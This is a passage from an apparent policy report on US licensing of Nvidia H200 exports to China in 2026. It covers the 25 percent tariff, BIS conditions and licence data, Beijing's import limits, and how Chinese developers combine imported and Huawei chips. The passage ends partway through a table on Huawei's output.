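American customs law usually refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports, but the proclamation rules out this refund, known as drawback. Nvidia might otherwise have avoided the duty by using a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold and re-export goods without paying it. But BIS requires the test to take place in US "customs territory", and customs law treats these zones as outside that territory for tariff purposes, so Nvidia does not appear able to avoid the duty this way either.

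If Nvidia sold the full million H200s at a declared value of $40,000 each, the tariff would raise $10 billion.

### Why a tariff, and is it legal?

The administration doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it chose a tariff over a direct fee. The most likely reason is that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application, which made the 15 percent share of H20 revenue legally doubtful. A tariff has its own statutory basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It is also easier to collect because customs officers can demand it at the border, whereas the H20 payment remained only an "expectation".

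The tariff addresses part of the legal objection. Congress gave the president power over some imports, so it is harder to argue that he created a tax without authority. The money is also due when the chips are imported, not when Nvidia applies for a licence. But Trump had announced the 25 percent as a term of the approval, so a court could still decide that it is a licence fee. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* says that using Section 232 to carry out the Nvidia deal would be novel.

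The tariff is also an odd fit for the statute. The White House justified it by finding that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on imports. H200s bound for China don't add to that dependence, because they enter the United States only to meet a BIS requirement and nobody there will use them. According to the proclamation, imports of AI chips threaten security when they don't help build up the American supply chain, but while these chips don't help build it up, that doesn't explain what the threat is.

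The route through the United States also strengthens the constitutional objection, because H200s leave for China from an American port and H20s did not. The government would have to argue that the tariff taxes imports rather than exports, even though it exempts most chips that stay in the country.

### Can BIS enforce the conditions?

Much of the criticism concerned the decision to sell the chips at all. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, Matt Pottinger told a congressional hearing in January that H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" and asked Congress for guardrails. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, thought the exports were "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China already has plenty of engineers and electricity.

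Critics of the rule argue that BIS can't verify the conditions that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the rule's effect to depend less on how strict it looks than on how well the US government can audit chips in China, where it has little leverage. This seems right, but much more so for some clauses than others. BIS can check a chip's performance and Nvidia's American sales without leaving the United States. For remote access, military use and the handling of trained models, it relies mainly on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it sees fit, but doesn't say how it would inspect a Chinese company's cloud records.

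BIS can verify compliance with the cap fairly easily, but the cap is too high to constrain much. By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Even this total for both companies is below the cap of roughly 1 million for the H200 alone.

With a cap that high, exports are limited in practice mainly by the judgement of the officials who review each application. In November 2026 The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster. Two of its sources said that in some cases he told them to go ahead over other departments' objections (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). If the report is accurate, case-by-case review was a weaker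 safeguard than the rule's long list of conditions suggests.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler defended the rule by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". According to the rule, its conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal is much less demanding than the original one of denying China good chips, and a 50 percent cap fits it reasonably well. Kessler also told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had shipped, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). This was a fair reply to claims that China was already receiving H200s in bulk, but it didn't answer the complaint about the cap.

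A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, argued that licensed sales to vetted customers are different from smuggling to unknown buyers. He has a point, since with a licence, BIS at least knows who has the chips and where they are. But that helps only if licensed chips replace smuggled ones, and a buyer that wants as much computing power as possible could take both. Nvidia based its case on the claim that Huawei would otherwise fill the orders, rather than on the details of the rule. If that is right, the weakness of the conditions matters less, because Chinese companies would have had similar computing power anyway, with no American conditions attached.

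## From licences to deliveries: H200 sales in 2026

Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips under the policy Trump announced in December 2025. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, but Nvidia's revenue suggests Chinese buyers had received only about 60,000 H200s by late October. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was withholding permission for large imports. In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. That month a House committee also published the licence data, which added to a dispute over how carefully BIS had checked the buyers.

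### What companies requested and what BIS approved

Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, Commerce Department official David Peters told a House hearing that the department hadn't approved any sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. If he was right, BIS granted all the licences described below in roughly ten weeks.

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), called the disclosure the most detailed in the law's history. According to a BIS summary dated 11 May, reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026),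 companies had requested 3,444,160 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips since December, and BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17 percent |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9 percent |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5 percent |
| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1 percent |
| All others | 607,868 | 69 percent |
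| Total | 879,868 | 100 percent |

The committee singled out the four named companies because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies. The other buyers included ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the online retailer JD.com.

BIS approved more buyers after the May summary. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had recently received permission. The total for the year is therefore probably higher.

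The share of chips BIS approved, about one in four, is weak evidence of how strict it was. The January rule's cap ruled out anything close to 3.4 million chips, whoever the buyers were. Some applicants had also asked for very large quantities before the rule existed. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Tencent eventually received permission for about a third of that number.

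In the May records BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped".

### Beijing's limits on imports

Chinese companies needed their own government's permission to buy H200s, even when the US had licensed the sale. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has to approve each purchase, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. For months it approved almost none. In May, when BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms, Reuters found that none had received any H200s. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that exports were still "minimal".

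The Chinese government relaxed its position somewhat over the summer. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story recounting this report, says that officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference and that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. That would be less than a quarter of what BIS had already approved.

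The split between training and inference makes sense for Beijing. Chinese alternatives do not yet match the H200's capabilities, according to the same story. Reserving the H200 for training would let developers use it where it helps them most and leave Chinese chipmakers a large market in inference. The split also fits Beijing's earlier discouragement of the H20.

Officials also wanted most of the licensed chips to stay outside the mainland, and regulators pointed buyers towards Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, with a larger allowance for Tencent and its subsidiaries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) likewise reports that most of each allowance had to remain outside the mainland.

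Hong Kong was an obvious choice because it was one of very few places where a Chinese company could hope to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. Chinese companies had little chance of getting an American licence for data centres abroad, but American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese import policy treats it as separate from the mainland.

Hong Kong doesn't have enough spare electricity to run the chips. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H200s draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If ten companies each installed 100,000, the chips alone would need 700 megawatts. A rule that sends the chips there is therefore close to a refusal, although they could still be moved to the mainland quickly if Beijing changed its mind.

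All of this comes from unnamed sources. The planning agency and the industry ministry didn't answer Reuters' questions, and the limits may have been looser for some companies than for others.

Prices suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips if they could have. By the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A worldwide shortage of memory chips may explain part of the increase. Still, buyers had not lost interest in Nvidia, so Beijing's role is much clearer than it was with the H20.

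### How many H200s reached Chinese buyers

The first substantial deliveries came in the summer. The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. By early November, according to one of Reuters' sources, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia's revenue provides a check on these reports. On 17 November the company said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Presumably nearly all of these were H200s, since H20 sales had fallen to $10 million a quarter by January.

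Nvidia hasn't disclosed what it charged, so any estimate of the number of chips depends on an assumed price. The Institute for Progress collected prices of $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025. More recently, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reports that a Chinese university agreed on 21 October 2026 to pay 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two H200s. That is a resale price in a very tight market, and Nvidia probably charged large customers much less. The first row of the table is therefore based on a guess at a low bulk price.

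| Price per H200 | Basis | H200s bought by $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Assumed bulk discount | 80,000 |
| $40,000 | Low end of the 2025 prices | 60,000 |
| $55,000 | High end of the 2025 prices | 44,000 |
| $65,000 | University purchase, October 2026 | 37,000 |

About 60,000 seems the best single estimate. Big customers usually get discounts, but Nvidia had to cover the 25 percent tariff and knew its buyers had few alternatives.

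This fits the reported deliveries well. At $40,000 a chip, the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received would account for $800 million. The remaining $1.6 billion would buy another 40,000, enough for four more companies to get 10,000 each, which is consistent with the "several" companies Reuters' source described.

Sales before this quarter would add little. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), an automated news summary, puts H200 shipments to customers based in China at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Kessler's testimony in mid-July suggests that the true figure was far below that limit, which would itself be a large sum. Some chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries, in quantities that Reuters' sources described as small.

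Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting to enter the mainland. Chinese companies can't have paid for these chips, because at $40,000 each they would have brought Nvidia $24 billion, ten times what it reported. They were most likely unsold stock. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may well be the same chips.

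Even so, moving 600,000 chips to Hong Kong would have been a huge operation. If they had all passed through the United States, as the January rule requires, Nvidia would have owed about $6 billion in tariffs at a declared value of $40,000 each. The company described its shipments under the programme as "limited". Perhaps it counted only completed sales, or many of the chips were somewhere else. In either case, the 600,000 figure shouldn't be added to the delivery total.

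The stages then look like this:

| Stage | Chips | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Companies requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 | 100 percent |
| BIS approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 26 percent |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 6 percent |
| Nvidia sold, quarter to 25 October 2026 (estimate) | 37,000–80,000 | 1–2 percent |

The first two rows include AMD's chips and the last does not.

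Sixty thousand H200s are about 60,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 210,000 for all the H20s that China had accumulated by April 2025. The H200s are useful, particularly for training, but the buyers had to share them. At 35 percent utilisation, a company with 10,000 H200s would need about 11 months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or less if it combined them with other chips.

### Did BIS check the buyers?

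Most of the public evidence against BIS's reviews concerns two little-known companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, neither of which is a large AI developer. BIS approved New Matrix to build H200s into servers, a step required before anyone can use the chips. A company that does this work handles the chips before they reach the final customer, so it has a good opportunity to divert them.

*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation in Turkish translation, describes a visit to New Matrix's registered address in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The building was an empty shell, with wires hanging where the lights should have been, and its directory didn't list the company. New Matrix was 17 months old, and its owner had links to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*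 (彭, 2026) reports that two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front, which the government has not confirmed.

Maginfra's office was empty too. The newspaper found that Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). These ties are more worrying than the empty office. A young company might register an address before it moves in, but the ties suggest that Inspur could get access to chips it would probably be refused under its own name.

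In the documents the House committee released, both companies appeared in several of Nvidia's applications, along with a third, Aivres Systems. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and a 17-month-old company with no visible staff received the same rating, so it can't help officials decide which buyers need a closer look.

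None of this shows that anyone diverted a licensed H200. Few had shipped, and the published reports don't give the number New Matrix was supposed to handle. But BIS is supposed to judge this risk before the chips leave, and the reporters found the warning signs with a site visit and a search of public records.

The second complaint is about the large buyers. Chris McGuire, the former official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of Chinese chips, found it "astonishing" that companies listed as military accounted for over 30 percent of the chips sent to China. Those companies, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, did have 31 percent of approvals, but most of the chips had only been approved, not sent. He doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review.

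This complaint seems weaker than the one about New Matrix. The Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, and the list doesn't by itself prohibit exports. Companies like Alibaba and Tencent were also widely expected to be among the main customers for the H200. An administration that considered these customers unacceptable would have had little reason to permit the sales, so the complaint is largely about the policy and only partly about how BIS carried it out.

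BIS replied that it consults several government agencies on licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on its denials as well as its approvals. The consultation doesn't settle much because, according to The Information, Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports faster and sometimes overrode the agencies BIS consulted. Stanciuc notes that The Information's sources described this pressure as coming "in recent months", so it may have affected later licences more than those in the May summary. The denials would be better evidence, but coverage of the release gives only their totals. If BIS turned down suspicious buyers and not just excessive quantities, publishing those cases would help its defence considerably.

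Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that BIS had attached strict conditions to limited volumes. AMD said it complied with American export laws. After the data came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Some financial analysts thought the numbers were unremarkable. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, an investment research firm, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one in four and evidently wasn't approving everything "willy nilly". He called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the market.

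Rasgon is right that 60,000 chips hardly matter to Nvidia's sales or to the global supply of computing power. But the licences covered nearly 15 times as many, and the relevant comparison for national security is with what China already has. If Beijing had let in all the chips BIS approved, Chinese training capacity would have increased greatly. Deliveries stayed small mainly because of a decision in Beijing, so they are poor evidence that BIS was careful.

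### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia announced the halt on its earnings call of 17 November, two days before the committee published the licence data. Colette Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included no such sales. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's limits are one possible reason Nvidia gave up these sales, but they explain only why sales were low. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that Chinese import policy had held sales back. Yet the limits had been in place for months, and Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of chips under them. It apparently had hundreds of thousands more ready for buyers willing to pay high prices. Beijing was also reportedly prepared to let in up to 200,000 chips, perhaps three times as many as had arrived.

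Political pressure in Washington fits the timing better. The New York Times had published its findings about New Matrix ten days earlier, Huang's resignation had drawn attention to Nvidia's ties with China, and several congressional committees wanted him to testify. Nvidia's board set up a national security committee. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These events suggest that Nvidia had come to see the licensed sales as more trouble than they were worth, though they don't prove that it stopped for political reasons.

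The licensed Hopper sales were also fairly easy for Nvidia to give up. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter, several times as much as those sales. Chinese companies were buying far more of Nvidia's other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Nvidia also may not have to write off its unsold H200s because, unlike the H20, they can be sold to customers elsewhere.

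BIS didn't revoke the licences when Nvidia stopped, as far as its public statements show, so the company could probably resume without a new policy decision. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November. Ten days later he told senators that the company's share of the Chinese market was practically zero, which doesn't suggest that H200 shipments had restarted.

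## Using imported chips alongside Chinese ones

Chinese companies received only about 60,000 H200s in 2026, so the value of those chips depends partly on how well they work with the companies' other chips. A company can run one training job on Nvidia and Chinese chips together, use them for separate jobs, or adapt its software so that a job can move between them. Running a single training job on both is possible but difficult. Using them for separate jobs is much easier, and it allows chips bought only for inference to increase a company's training capacity by freeing other chips for training.

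### One training run on two kinds of chip

Chips that train a model together work in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and update the model. None can move on until all have finished, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes.

Suppose a company adds 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs to a cluster of 10,000 H200s and gives every chip the same amount of work. McGuire cites an estimate by DeepSeek researchers that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, which has the same peak computing rate as an H200. The H200s would finish early and sit idle until the 910Cs were done, so the 11,000 chips would do the work of only 6,600 H200s. The company would be better off without the Huawei chips. If it gave each 910C 60 percent of an H200's workload, all the chips would finish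 together and do the work of 10,600 H200s.

Dividing training work between faster and slower chips is hard in practice. Engineers often split a large model by its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and a faster chip can take on more layers only if it has the memory to hold them. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier methods on clusters that mixed two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. The slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, which left up to 32 percent of the computing power idle. *ETH* instead varied how much data each group of chips processed, which takes no extra memory, and training ran up to twice as fast.

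The chips also need to exchange results, but Nvidia's and Huawei's communication libraries don't work with each other. The simplest workaround is to send the data through each server's main processor, which is slow. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a library that moves data directly between different makers' chips, which cut the average delay about tenfold. The paper's system also gives each kind of chip its own block of the model's layers, because neighbouring blocks exchange much less data than the chips within a block. In one test of that arrangement, going back to the slow route lengthened each training step by only 10 percent, while dividing the layers evenly, regardless of the chips' speed, lengthened it by 26 percent.

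Different makers' chips also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they add numbers in different orders and round them differently. If only one chip supports a fast low-precision number format, the shared job has to use a format that both support. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on four kinds of chip. The model's error differed on average by 0.4 to 1.2 percent from its error on an Nvidia A100. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), Ant Group's report on its Ling 2.0 models, gives an average difference of less than 0.1 percent between Hopper and other chips. These gaps look manageable, although 300 steps is too few to show whether they would grow over months of training.

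### Results from mixed clusters

Tang and colleagues ran their main tests on a 100-billion-parameter model, using up to 2,432 chips whose makers they don't name. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) combined the H200 with AMD's MI325X, the two chips BIS gave as examples in its January 2026 rule.

| Test | Chips | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, larger batch | 768 of three kinds; 1,024 of four kinds | 100 billion parameters | 109 and 104 percent of the chips' combined speed when used separately |
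| Tang and colleagues, same batch | As above | 100 billion | 90 and 77 percent |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 H200s and 8 MI325Xs | 8 billion | 94 to 98 percent of the speed on H200s alone |
| Yu and colleagues | Up to 1,024 Ascend 910Bs of two versions | 175 billion | Up to twice as fast as earlier software for mixed clusters |

A batch is the data that the cluster processes before each update of the model. Efficiency could exceed 100 percent because some of the chips had too little memory to train the model efficiently alone, but in the mixed cluster they could take the layers that need less memory. Those results also depend on a batch three or four times as large, and developers can't keep enlarging the batch without getting less out of each update. The results with the same batch size are probably a better guide for a developer who wants to finish one run sooner. Even at 77 percent efficiency,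 the 1,024 chips trained the model about 2.3 times as fast as the best group of 256 alone.

Hu and colleagues' result is less informative about Chinese chips because the test involved only two servers, and the H200 and MI325X ran at nearly the same speed, so neither sat idle for long while the other finished. Even so, training often hung during development, and the researchers warn that dividing the model badly can make a mixed cluster slower than its slowest server alone.

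No published test appears to have combined H200s and Ascends in one large training run. Companies can also avoid the problem by training only on Chinese chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 4,900 H100s by the DeepSeek researchers' estimate.

### Different jobs for different chips

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between imported and Chinese chips, because the chips that generate text don't have to run in sync with the chips that update the model.

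Yan and colleagues compared three groups of chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed group, which used H20s to generate text and H800s to update the model, was 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two.

The same approach works with Chinese chips. Engineers at the Chinese AI developer StepFun and a Beijing university tested it in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, updating models on H800s but generating text on H800s, Ascends and chips from Iluvatar, a smaller Chinese maker. They put the hourly cost at $2.00 for an H800 and $0.67 for an Ascend. Per dollar, the Ascend therefore offered 1.7 times the H800's memory bandwidth but slightly less computing power. A pool of only Chinese chips generated the most text per dollar, but adding H800s helped the longest answers finish sooner. The test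 was small, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a few dozen chips.

### How inference chips free H200s for training

A company can apply the same division to everything it runs. Suppose it has 100,000 H200s, uses 60 percent of them for inference, and then receives enough other chips, imported or Chinese, to handle half of that inference.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H200s used for inference | 60,000 | 30,000 |
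| H200s used for training | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilisation | 84 days | 48 days |

The company's training capacity rises by 75 percent, even if none of the new chips can train a model. A rule that allowed China to import chips only for inference would therefore do little to limit training.

The number of replacement chips depends on the workload. When memory speed is the limit, an H20 generates text about 83 percent as fast as an H200, so 36,000 H20s could replace 30,000 H200s. At $12,000 each, they would cost $432 million, compared with $1.2 billion for another 30,000 H200s at $40,000 each. If the service is busy enough to reach the chips' computing limits, the company would need about 200,000 H20s, costing $2.4 billion, and should buy H200s instead. It would need about 50,000 Ascend 910Cs if the 60 percent estimate holds for its workload.

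The example's weakest assumption may be that demand for inference stays the same. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also frequently slows down or fails. A company in that position might use every new chip to serve more customers, which would free no H200s.

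The freed H200s must also be close enough together, with fast enough links, to form a training cluster. This would be a problem for a company with some of its chips in Hong Kong and the rest on the mainland. The replacement chips need electricity and working software too.

The example also assumes that the company uses H200s for inference. Beijing reportedly wanted buyers to reserve them for training, and a company that followed this policy would have no H200s to free, though it might be using older Nvidia chips for inference. The numbers are also far larger than actual deliveries in 2026. The biggest buyers received about 10,000 H200s each, so the same shift would free 3,000.

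Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, sets out the opposing view that the H20 by itself doesn't enable frontier development. That is largely right for a company that owns only H20s. But the large Chinese developers also have stronger chips, and they can free those for training by moving inference to H20s, until there is no more inference to move.

### What Chinese developers use

DeepSeek has moved further towards Huawei than most. It trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s and has since used Ascends mainly for inference. In November 2026 a Chinese financial newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the newer Ascend 950. *The Huawei-DeepSeek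 Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

So far, the evidence that Ascends can train DeepSeek's models is more limited. The Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes far less computing than pre-training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

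Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their main models, Qwen and Doubao, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. ByteDance runs AI in search, advertising and many consumer apps, and the article describes inference as the more realistic use for Chinese chips there. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* cites it as an example of a company running AI on entirely domestic hardware and software. Ant Group trains its Ling models mainly on Hopper chips, occasionally on others, and uses H20s on a large scale for inference.

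Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *Chinese companies are ramping up homegrown AI chips* (2026), expected nearly the reverse. He thought training would move to Chinese chips and H200s would help meet demand for inference. DeepSeek's plans for V5 fit his forecast about training. But Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that China had to withdraw its demands that companies train on domestic chips. In 2026, most of these developers still seem to have preferred Nvidia chips for training, and Chinese chips were more competitive in inference.

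### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's. *MindVL* (2025), a paper about training models on Huawei's Ascend chips, lists a Huawei counterpart for each main part of CUDA, from the drivers to the libraries of ready-made calculations. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a framework that works with both platforms, so the top layer of code may need few changes when they switch. Most of the work is in the lower layers, which engineers have spent years tuning for Nvidia's chips. *MindVL* warns that simply adapting CUDA-based training software is expensive and loses performance, and argues for software built specifically for Ascend chips.

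*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Zheng Yu, July 2026) documents the work needed to run inference on Ascend chips. Yu set up two services on a 16-chip Ascend server, both using versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They needed twelve patches to the Ascend version of a popular inference program. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to make the services faster, because they caused crashes or wrong results. One fault silently corrupted the model's output, and low-level chip errors forced restarts under sustained load. One of the services eventually matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks. The services relied on some of the least-tested features, so a simpler model would probably have been easier to move. The study also wasn't a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips, so it is better evidence of the engineering effort than of lost speed.

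For training, the loss of speed can be large at first. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to study how training programs ran on Nvidia chips and to use those findings to rewrite the Ascend versions. The rewritten programs ran 1.7 times as fast on average across four tasks, and nearly twice as fast across 27 highly tuned versions of a small language-model program. The original Ascend versions had therefore run at only 50 to 60 percent of the speed the same chips could reach. The result also suggests that AI will make switching cheaper, since agents did work that would otherwise take skilled engineers.

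DeepSeek is also making it easier for others to use Ascends. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six software tools, including tools for matrix multiplication and communication between chips. In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascends for its own customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chu (2026) acknowledges in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that adapting inference software to Ascends had previously been slow and difficult.

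Shan and Patel already call Huawei's software "mature and well developed", which is hard to reconcile with the faults Yu found three months earlier. Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek has engineers who can write low-level code for the chips, while Yu depended on publicly available software. DeepSeek's releases should narrow that gap, though mostly for models built like its own.

Much of the work of switching from Nvidia chips is also fixed, because the same patches work on 16 chips or 50,000. A small laboratory may reasonably pay more for Nvidia chips to avoid that work. ByteDance or Alibaba can spread it over a huge number of chips, so CUDA probably gives the largest buyers the least reason to stay with Nvidia.

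## Whether Nvidia sales slow or speed Huawei

Nvidia's sales to China probably did little to slow Huawei through 2026. Chinese companies wanted far more AI chips than Huawei could make, so most imported chips added to China's computing power rather than replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia may still have hurt Huawei by keeping software developers on its own platform, and Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia if Chinese chipmakers ever produced enough to meet demand.

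### The two claims

Supporters of the sales say that each Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. They argue that Huawei then has less money to improve its chips and expand production, and that fewer developers write software for its Ascend chips, so it grows more slowly than it would under a ban. David Sacks made this case for the H20, saying "we can deprive Huawei of the market share in China", which Huawei could otherwise use to expand and compete with American companies abroad, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H20 AI chip ban was lifted*.

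Opponents of the sales say Huawei will sell every chip it can make whether or not Nvidia sells in China, because manufacturing and memory limit its output and the Chinese government steers buyers towards it. On this view, an Nvidia sale eases China's shortage and leaves Huawei's growth unchanged. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) used this reasoning in a July letter to Howard Lutnick, arguing that Chinese chipmakers couldn't match Nvidia's scale and so couldn't simply take over the demand for H20s.

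Which claim holds depends on how demand compares with supply. Imports displace Chinese chips only if imports and domestic output together exceed what buyers want. Suppose Chinese chipmakers can make 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and Nvidia offers another 1 million:

| | Demand | Chinese chips sold | Imports sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage | 3 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
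| Mild shortage, buyers prefer Nvidia | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Mild shortage, government makes buyers take Chinese chips first | 1.2 million | 1 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million |

Without imports, the total would be 1 million in every row. In the severe shortage, each import adds to the total. In the second row, 1 million imports add only 200,000 because they displace 800,000 sales by Chinese chipmakers. In the third row, the imports that get in add 200,000 and displace no Chinese sales.

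The table leaves out prices. Imports can lower Huawei's prices even while it sells every chip it makes, which would cut its profits but not its current output. The table also leaves out changes over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains the administration's worry that a fixed limit on American chips would hand the Chinese market to Huawei once it could match the best chips the limit allowed. A policy that only adds to China's computing power today could therefore displace Chinese chips later.

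### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because nobody outside the company knows how much foreign memory it has stockpiled. The table converts the estimates to H100-equivalents by peak computing rate. Following Epoch AI, an Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and an Ascend 950, the 2026 model, as about 0.5.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
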